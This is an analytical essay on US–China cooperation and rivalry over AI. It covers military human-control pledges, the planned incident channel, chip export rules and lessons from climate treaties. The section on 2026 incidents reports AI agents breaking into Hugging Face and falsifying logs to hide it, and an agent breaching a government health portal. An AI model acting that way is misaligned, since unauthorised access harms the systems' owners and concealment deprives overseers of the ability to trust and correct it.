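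The second understanding is broader and much vaguer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 20 November 2026, after Trump had met Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions in the same interview. One was that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI" (superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

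Those are different promises. Suppose an officer orders an attack and releases a thousand drones, each of which finds its own target. The attack keeps the second promise because a person was involved in launching it, but it breaks the first because nobody was involved in the drones' thousand decisions about whom to strike. The Pentagon could build everything it has planned for the Autonomous Warfare Command and still keep the second promise.

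VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. By that account, the Chinese summary omitted a point that Bessent ranked among the trip's major achievements. Without a Chinese version or a joint text, outsiders have only the American account and cannot tell what Xi promised, or whether he regards it as a promise at all. The Lima understanding was narrower, but there is better evidence for it.

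### Do states accept only limits that cost them nothing?

The table sets each measure beside a rough judgement of what keeping it would cost the armed forces. "Abstention" includes voting against a measure.

| Measure | United States | China | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of The Hague, 2023 | Commitment | Commitment | Very small |
| Principles of Seoul, 2024 | Commitment | Abstention | Very small |
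| Principles of A Coruña, 2026 | Abstention | Abstention | Very small |
| Experts' elements, 2026 | Commitment | Commitment | Small, mostly existing law |
| UN call for negotiations, 2026 | Abstention | Abstention | Perhaps large, depending on the rules |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Commitment | Commitment | Small at present |
| Human involvement in major operations, 2026 | Commitment, according to Bessent | Unconfirmed | Small at present |

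The commitments on the list require little of either country. Neither has given up a weapon, a programme or a planned use of AI, and nor has Russia, which joined the consensus on the experts' elements. Bessent said explicitly that the Shenzhen agreement would not affect the competition. Sceptics would expect commitments this limited, but they also expect defection to follow, and there has been none to observe.

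The burden of accepting limits does not fully explain these refusals, though, because both countries also refused the A Coruña principles, which would have imposed almost no burden on them. The American refusals fit a wider hostility to international rules. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. As with the Paris Agreement, American policy on these questions changed more visibly with a new president than with any change in the danger.

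A limit can prevent an accident even when states give up little by accepting it. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few, and he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Having a person check the warning took away nothing that Soviet commanders wanted, and it may have prevented a nuclear war.

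The sceptics could reply that no agreement required the Soviet Union to have Petrov assess its missile warnings, and that a promise to keep people in control adds nothing if governments already do so for their own reasons. But those reasons could weaken if a government came to believe that its rival had automated its forces and could strike within seconds. It might then remove its own human checks to keep up. In such an assurance game, where each side prefers to keep people in charge as long as the other does, even a promise that requires no sacrifice can help to keep them in charge in both countries, provided the other side believes it.

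A pledge to keep a person in control is hard to verify, because a command post looks the same from outside with or without one, and a software update could remove that control overnight. The Lima and Shenzhen understandings therefore depend on each side recognizing that the other has its own interest in avoiding a mistaken war. That interest is strong for nuclear weapons but much weaker for a drone strike on a supply truck.

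Human involvement can also become a formality. In an invented example, a warning system reports an attack by mistake once every ten years. If the officer on duty rejects nine false alarms in ten, a mistaken response happens about once a century. If the officer has one minute to decide, has learned to trust the machine and rejects only half of them, a mistaken response happens about once every 20 years. A person is involved in both cases, so both would satisfy either of Bessent's versions.

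The second case is more likely if armed forces adopt AI to decide faster. The time an officer spends checking a recommendation then gives the enemy more time to act, so a promise that is easy to keep today could become harder to keep as the systems improve. Liao warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. He added that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war, and urged governments to do that "homework before paying a terrible price".

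## Has US–China cooperation on AI safety survived their rivalry?

The United States and China avoided binding limits on military AI but dealt with each other over the safety of civilian systems. These contacts have stopped and restarted since 2023 without producing a binding rule. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. That month the United States also accused Chinese firms of copying American models, and two months later it tightened its controls on chips.

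### From Bletchley to Beijing

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Russia did not. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The signatories promised to study the risks together but took on no specific duties.

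Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and reportedly pressed for relief from chip controls, which American officials had said beforehand were not negotiable. This attempt to link the talks to chip controls failed, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

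A week later China attended an AI summit in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement. The two countries still cooperated at the United Nations that year, where China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The new Trump administration refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. The American refusal is weak evidence about cooperation on AI safety, because the Paris text had much less to do with catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration.

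Meanwhile each country was promoting institutions that suited it. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of government institutes that test AI models, and China was not a member. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The United States has since asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

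Direct talks returned to the agenda when Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but accounts differ on what they decided. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that the two countries had agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety but had announced few details. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. They probably agreed to talk and left the arrangements for later.

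### The September agreement

The arrangements came four months later, in trade talks. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to the White House that week. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that they sought agreements on trade, AI and critical minerals, and that their most urgent business was a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

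After the summit, each government published its own version of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical. In both, the countries agree to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November" where the Chinese government wrote "in November", and used "super intelligence" where the Chinese text had AI.

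The White House quickly limited what the agreement might become. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan). A Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue (彭, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. Sharing test methods would go further than sending warnings, because it could change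 how developers handle a model before anything goes wrong. But Bessent expected these exchanges to come from later talks. Even the channel was still in preparation, since Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he spoke of establishing it.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. By early December neither government appeared to have published anything about the meeting or its results. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but their conversation could not replace the detailed work that officials still had to do on the channel. If the session was delayed, the two governments missed a date they had set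 themselves, but that would not mean that either had abandoned the dialogue.

### Chips and copied models

The United States and China have cooperated on AI safety while competing over AI. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit, and both the cooperation and the competition have continued since.

| Date | AI safety | Rivalry |
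|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2023 | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration | Washington tightens chip controls two weeks before |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | China protests there against American restrictions |
| February 2025 | China signs the Paris statement; the United States does not | Vance warns other governments against authoritarian partners in AI |
| September 2026 | First AI dialogue under the trade mechanism; agreement on an incident channel | Washington accuses six Chinese firms of copying models |
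| November 2026 | Second session planned | Washington restricts Chinese firms' use of chips in other countries |

The copying dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one to gain some of its abilities at much lower cost. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the activity. The Straits Times reports that China called the accusation "groundless". He and Bessent still held their AI dialogue twelve days later.

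The new chip rule closes a gap in the older controls, under which a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in another country's data centre. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the duty can apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts renting them to such a company. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well.

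The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for frontier models in rules such as New York's RAISE Act. A Chinese firm can therefore rent enough computing power abroad for ordinary business use, but far too little to train a frontier model from scratch.

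American policy has loosened in some respects. The same rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports that the government had already said it would not enforce. The government has also licensed some H200 sales to China, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The safety talks and the chip rule came partly from the same officials. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the American government was split over issuing the rule. So within a week, Bessent promoted the dialogue in New York and his Treasury Department helped restrict China's access to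 computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

Trump and Xi still met for an hour. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding, a brief hug and warm opening remarks. Beijing's restraint over a rule aimed directly at Chinese companies is notable, because in 2022 it suspended climate talks over an American politician's visit to Taiwan. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, which may help explain the restraint. China wanted the truce, which now runs to 10 January 2027, and breaking off AI talks could have put it at risk. But the link also means that a breakdown over tariffs or minerals could end the AI dialogue, even if neither side had any complaint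 about AI safety.

### Did the incidents of 2026 bring the two sides together?

The dangers of AI became much easier to see in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, and Chow reports that high-level concern about AI risks then rose in both the United States and China. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to VOA, the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

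These incidents tested the rival predictions about salience. At first sight, the sceptics' opponents predicted more accurately, since the United States and China agreed on an incident channel about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

But the attack cannot explain the decision to talk, because Trump and Xi had agreed to that, at least in principle, two months earlier. The release of Mythos came early enough to have influenced them, but there is stronger evidence that they were influenced by the wish for a trade settlement. The officials in charge of the trade talks also ran the AI dialogue, and they held its first session during a round of trade talks. The Washington summit also produced agreements on tariffs, coal and pandas, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.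 When relations improve on this many subjects at once, AI talks might well follow even without an AI incident to prompt them. The Geneva talks of 2024 also grew out of a summit, and no comparable AI accident had come before them.

Trump does not seem to have acted out of fear, either. He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone in Washington and said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump finds it easier to approve discussions because he is confident that the United States is ahead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If so, Trump might lose interest once China looked close to catching up.

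The incidents probably had more effect on what the governments discussed than on their decision to meet, which came from trade diplomacy. Accounts of the May summit mention talks on AI safety in general, and Bessent spoke at the time about keeping powerful models from malign actors. By September the United States was proposing an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. A government that had just watched a company lose control of hundreds of agents would have good reason to want one. No published document confirms the connection, but the order of events is consistent with it.

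It is just as hard to show that the incidents made the two countries race harder. The chip rule came after them, but National Law Review calls it "long-awaited", and it was meant to close an existing gap. The accusations of copying also escalated earlier complaints. The clearest sign of fear and rivalry growing together is an essay of 12 September in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world".

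The events of 2026 therefore count against the simplest version of the sceptical argument, in which alarm drives governments apart. They test the full version only mildly. The United States and China had no demanding AI commitment to break when the alarm came, and the one they then made did not require either to slow down. The incidents also did not set them against each other, because the known victims were an American platform and an Australian government website. The researcher Christopher LaRoche considers a harder case in a 15 November article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted in The Straits Times. He writes that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking.

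### How an incident channel might work

The governments have published almost nothing about how the channel will operate, and the most detailed proposals come from analysts. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

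Domestic reporting matters because a government can only warn others about accidents it knows of. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, indicates that the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended. If the target had been a Chinese bank, officials in Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week.

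If companies report accidents poorly, a channel could make some of them more dangerous. Suppose that American AI agents break into Chinese networks 100 times, and that 50 of the intrusions are accidents and 50 are attacks. The United States telephones Beijing whenever it learns of an accident, but companies report only half of their accidents in time, so Beijing gets 25 calls. Of the 75 intrusions without a call, 50 are attacks, so the chance that one of them is an attack is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if there were no channel. The channel clears up 25 misunderstandings but makes the other 25 accidents look more hostile. Better reporting would leave fewer such accidents, though each would look even more hostile. An attacker could also call and pretend that an intrusion was an accident, so warnings would have to contain details that the other side could check.

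The United States has only parts of such a reporting system. New York's 72-hour deadline is state law, and the federal government has a voluntary accord with six companies. *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (Mediafax, citing Reuters) reports that by the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. The companies have also promised controls to stop models from unexpectedly gaining access to other systems, with minimum standards due by the end of January 2027. These steps could help a company notice an incident, but the published terms do not mention a duty to report it to the government quickly.

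#### What would count as an incident

Analysts disagree about where to set the threshold for a warning. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, for instance if an AI system knocked a hospital offline by mistake. Under Triolo's threshold, the two sides would exchange warnings more often and get used to the procedure, but they would also reveal more. Under Chan's, they might first use the channel in the middle of an emergency.

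Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks a warning should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The September agreement doesn't settle any of this. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu also wants to know "who sits at each end" of the channel.

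Secrecy limits what either side will say. If a government reports that one of its country's models has broken into a power station, it also reveals that the model can do it. Triolo thinks a channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that how long it lasts will depend on how the two countries protect sensitive information.

#### Who answers the telephone

Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. According to The Straits Times, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington said was an accident. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases Beijing showed its anger by not talking. An AI channel staffed by engineers might avoid some of this, since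 a technical warning between engineers carries less political weight than a call between ministers.

The two countries' armed forces have been rebuilding their own channels. US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November as part of their crisis communication working group. UA.News called it the group's first meeting, but Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes it as the fourth, so it was probably the first since the September summit. The delegates were mid-ranking officials, including Cynthia Karras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

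After the September summit, Beijing also announced that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress has been slow because views differ within the American administration. None of these military talks is specifically about AI, but they would matter if an AI system caused a scare at sea or in the air, because the officers involved would have to explain themselves through whatever lines of communication existed.

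### Is the dialogue for show?

The harshest descriptions of the September summit come from the press. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* describes Xi's visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the two countries may not be able to achieve much more than such limited results. He said the United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, a laggard that close behind may risk using an unsafe system if it is sufficiently afraid of losing. McGuire still sees some value in dialogue because it can help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

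Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS in Singapore, calls the alert system an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but he told The Straits Times that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change." He also points out that the arrangement leaves out companies, whose systems are the most likely to cause an incident.

Others favour a modest start. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says the proposed alert system could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for managing AI crises. He thinks it requires both sides to recognise that they share certain weaknesses, but does not require strategic trust. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the most realistic aim for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. George Chen of The Asia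 Group, an American consultancy, expects substantive progress only once the two countries trust each other. He says China sees the "zero sum" American attitude to AI as the main obstacle.

Some Americans value the talks for competitive reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July that dialogue shows the United States where China is going with AI. She argued that it would be a mistake to lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". If Chinese officials expect the Americans to attend for that reason, they will share as little as possible. But the same motive gives both governments a reason to keep attending even without goodwill.

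Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States wants "strategic stability" with China, not its "strangulation", but still insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. An agreement to report accidents could fit those aims, but one that would slow the AI race is much less likely to. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

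## Which lessons from climate treaties apply to AI?

If an AI arms control treaty is as unlikely as Chan expects, governments will have to look for smaller agreements, and climate diplomacy offers some models. Several proposals for AI borrow from the Paris Agreement or the ozone treaty. How well they would work depends on how closely AI resembles the problems those treaties addressed, and most of the differences make cooperation on AI harder.

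### Six differences between climate and AI

| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | Effect on cooperation over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | Dozens of large emitters | Two leading states | Easier |
| Speed of harm | Decades | Possibly days or weeks | Mostly harder |
| Agreement on the science | Broad | Slight | Harder |
| Visibility of conduct | Fuel use reveals emissions | Outsiders see buildings, not the work inside | Harder |
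| Lasting power for a leader | None | Possible | Harder |
| Control of the activity | Nearly every firm and household | A few companies | Easier to reach, harder to supervise |

The main advantage of an AI treaty over a climate treaty is that it depends on fewer states. The United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, according to Chatham House. In Barrett's theory, two states can sustain full cooperation because each knows that leaving would end the deal, whereas a climate treaty has to hold dozens of emitters together. This advantage may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten warn in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that dangerous capabilities may come to require less computing power, which would let more actors break an agreement.

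The speed of AI development has mixed effects on cooperation. Leaders who expect AI to cause harm while they are in office have more reason to act than they do on climate. But negotiations are slow, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the technology may have changed by the time they end. An online essay, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), adds that climate cooperation grows out of decades of small, reversible decisions, which let states watch one another and respond. In the most pessimistic models of an AI race, there is only one round, and whoever finishes first wins permanently.

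Governments also lack firm scientific conclusions about AI like those the IPCC provides on climate. The United States and China both took part in an international scientific report on AI safety in 2024, but companies still run most of the technical tests on their own models, and Chatham House notes that they have commercial reasons to withhold the results. The UN's new scientific panel may not study military systems. The US withdrawals from climate agreements show that settled science is not enough to keep a state in a treaty. But without settled science, nobody can say where the danger begins, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when participants faced that kind of uncertainty.

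Outsiders can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns, but they cannot easily tell what a data centre is computing. A lead in AI might also give a state a permanent hold over a rival, while burning more coal does not. This last difference probably matters most, because it gives a state a reason to break an AI agreement, and climate policy has no equivalent.

A handful of companies build frontier AI, much as a few firms made most of the world's CFCs, so a government that wants to restrain its AI industry has few companies to deal with. But DuPont, one of those firms, expected to sell the substitutes for CFCs, while an AI company that slows down has no substitute to sell. AI companies are also much stronger than their regulators. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute when it set it up in 2023, which Chatham House says is less than major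 private laboratories spend in a week. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* adds that most states are wary of regulating firmly in case the work moves elsewhere.

### Making it costly to leave

The United States faced no formal penalty for leaving the Paris Agreement. Josephine Schwab, who leads a research team at the Arcadia Impact AI Safety Governance Taskforce, thinks this is partly why Paris failed, and suggests that an AI treaty should imitate the trade limits in the ozone treaty. For example, members could restrict a departing state's access to their markets or increase its companies' legal liability.

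For this to work, the remaining members must control something the departing state needs and be willing to withhold it. Withholding access to advanced chips and models would put strong pressure on most countries but only weak pressure on the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and build many of the best models.

Other countries do control some of the steps in making a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and two of the three producers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Together these suppliers could nearly halt American AI development. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and the suppliers would be cutting off some of their best customers.

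Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state gains 6 by leaving a treaty, and that each of the nine remaining members can make it lose 1 by cutting off trade. A member that joins the embargo loses 2, because it gives up access to the leader's technology. If all nine join, the leader would lose 9 by leaving, so it has no reason to go. But each member can avoid its own loss by leaving the embargo to the others, and if four drop out, the leader would lose only 5, so it leaves. The ozone treaty largely avoided this problem because its members lost little by refusing to trade in CFCs.

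The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold chips that China does not receive carries no weight. Joining an agreement would first have to give China access to chips that it could later lose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes one way to do this. If the United States could check how a buyer used exported chips, it could replace some of its broad bans with conditional sales. Leaving the agreement would then carry a real penalty, but only if the checks worked.

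### Thresholds that keep up with the models

Climate and ozone treaties set limits in measurable units, such as tonnes of a named gas. An AI treaty could similarly attach duties to any model above a measurable threshold. Existing thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, and the European Union applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

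Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, raising a threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend for the EU, offsets only about 20 months of growth. A threshold could rise automatically with the frontier, which would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a model that regulators considered dangerous last year would no longer be covered this year, even though it was no safer.

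Better algorithms create a further gap because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Distillation, the copying technique at the centre of the American complaints against Chinese firms, can do the same. Ansari also finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers to report their own figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

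Schwab would prefer legally binding thresholds based on what a model can do. For instance, a developer might have to stop if its model gave an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. Such thresholds are closer to the actual danger and still work when training becomes cheaper. But they depend on good tests, and someone has to keep writing new ones as models improve. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a government proved beyond doubt that a model scored below the limit, the model might still be dangerous if the test measured the wrong thing.

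The ozone treaty's members tightened their limits as they learned more. An AI treaty would probably need to revise its limits much more often, and each revision would give a reluctant state another chance to object.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A military rival is more likely to accept a limit if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up the most powerful form of AI and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not building weapons.

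In the model, two states build up AI knowledge through research. In each period, a state that pays for research may make a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. At some level of knowledge, which neither state knows in advance, a discovery produces "transformative AI". The winner then gains a benefit in every later period and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard starts researching or the leader stops sharing, both go back to racing. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only one is experimenting. The pact holds because a state can reward its rival's past restraint, which it could not do in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

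When ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable, whether a pact holds depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, both states keep the pact if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard thinks it can win and prefers to race. If it is three ahead, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

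Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's cost in this example from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap. The laggard would willingly give up the race, but the leader has so little to fear from racing that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard sometimes works when paying it cash does not. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader can stop paying without risking a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. According to *The IAEA Solution*, sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard keeps the ability to start racing again.

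The pact also does not need perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager tested one version in which the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, and another in which the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The pact survives in both under some conditions. For example, secret research may not be worthwhile if it is expensive and likely to cause an accident that would reveal it.

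Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries without these weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Before the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968, the two superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. However, some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, and the historian Dane Swango doubts that the United States ever saw the treaty as this kind of bargain.

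For AI, the pact would require China to accept second place permanently. The model ends when the leader succeeds, so it includes no promise about how the leader would treat the laggard afterwards, which a Chinese government would want to know first. Washington would have to share AI discoveries with a military rival, while its current policy is to deny that rival chips. The pact also does nothing to slow the leader, whose experiments may be more dangerous than the laggard's. No one knows how many "discoveries" separate the two countries, so no one can tell whether the gap is the right size.

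### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes a much less ambitious proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and researchers would meet to warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the proposal does not depend on them.

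Sheehan expects two benefits. A safer Chinese system is less likely to cause an accident that reaches the United States, and a safer American system is less likely to cause one that reaches China. Each side would also learn something about what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders tend to assume that their rival has abandoned caution. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to take Chinese assurances on trust, but thinks that after enough technical discussion they can usually tell whether their counterparts have seriously studied a risk.

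China would bring regulatory experience to these talks as well. It has spent four years building a system in which developers must register and test their models, and it adjusts the rules often. Sheehan thinks American regulators could learn from how this system works, but doesn't want the United States to copy China's controls on speech.

The proposal has some of the strengths of the Paris Agreement, which also lets each state set its own target. National AI safety measures should survive a diplomatic quarrel, as American and Chinese climate policies did when Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in 2022.

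Its weakness is that a state acting only for its own reasons will stop at the level of safety that suits itself, and has no reason to take precautions that mainly protect others. Better information about a rival's caution may be enough to make a state hold back in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Sheehan concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

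Sheehan also insists that the dialogue should not become an exchange of more Chinese safety work for more chips, because a government that makes systems safe only as a concession will do it badly. That worry is reasonable when nobody can measure the effort, but it applies less to an act that inspectors can confirm. Refusing all such exchanges would also rule out the conditional chip sales that Baker and colleagues describe.

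### Which safety research could rivals share?

Any exchange of technical knowledge could help a rival's armed forces. Bucknall and colleagues try to identify the subjects on which this danger is smallest. For each area of research, they ask whether working together would advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

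| Area of research | Main danger in sharing it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Inspectors learn about hardware; a rival hides a backdoor | Less difficult |
| Protocols and standards | States shape the rules to favour their own firms | Less difficult |
| Shared infrastructure | Partners reuse computing power and software for other ends | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | More difficult |

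Verification research suits cooperation because it usually confirms a claim about a system without improving the system. For example, a method for proving how much computation a training run used would not make the next model more capable. The largest risk is sabotage, since a state that helped design the method could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

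Protocols are agreed procedures, and most record what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on a common definition of an AI incident, which the planned US–China channel still lacks. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights from theft without disclosing how any company protects its own.

Shared infrastructure could include a joint computing cluster for safety research, but the same cluster could train a dangerous model. Software for running tests carries less risk, and national AI safety institutes have already held a joint exercise using tools built by Britain and Singapore.

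Evaluations are the clearest example of how safety research can improve capability. Testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model so they can learn how much harm it could do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers to many problems, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. A rival can also use a test for dangerous abilities as a target when developing its own models. If the test covers cyberattacks, it may reveal which weaknesses in a country's networks worry its government.

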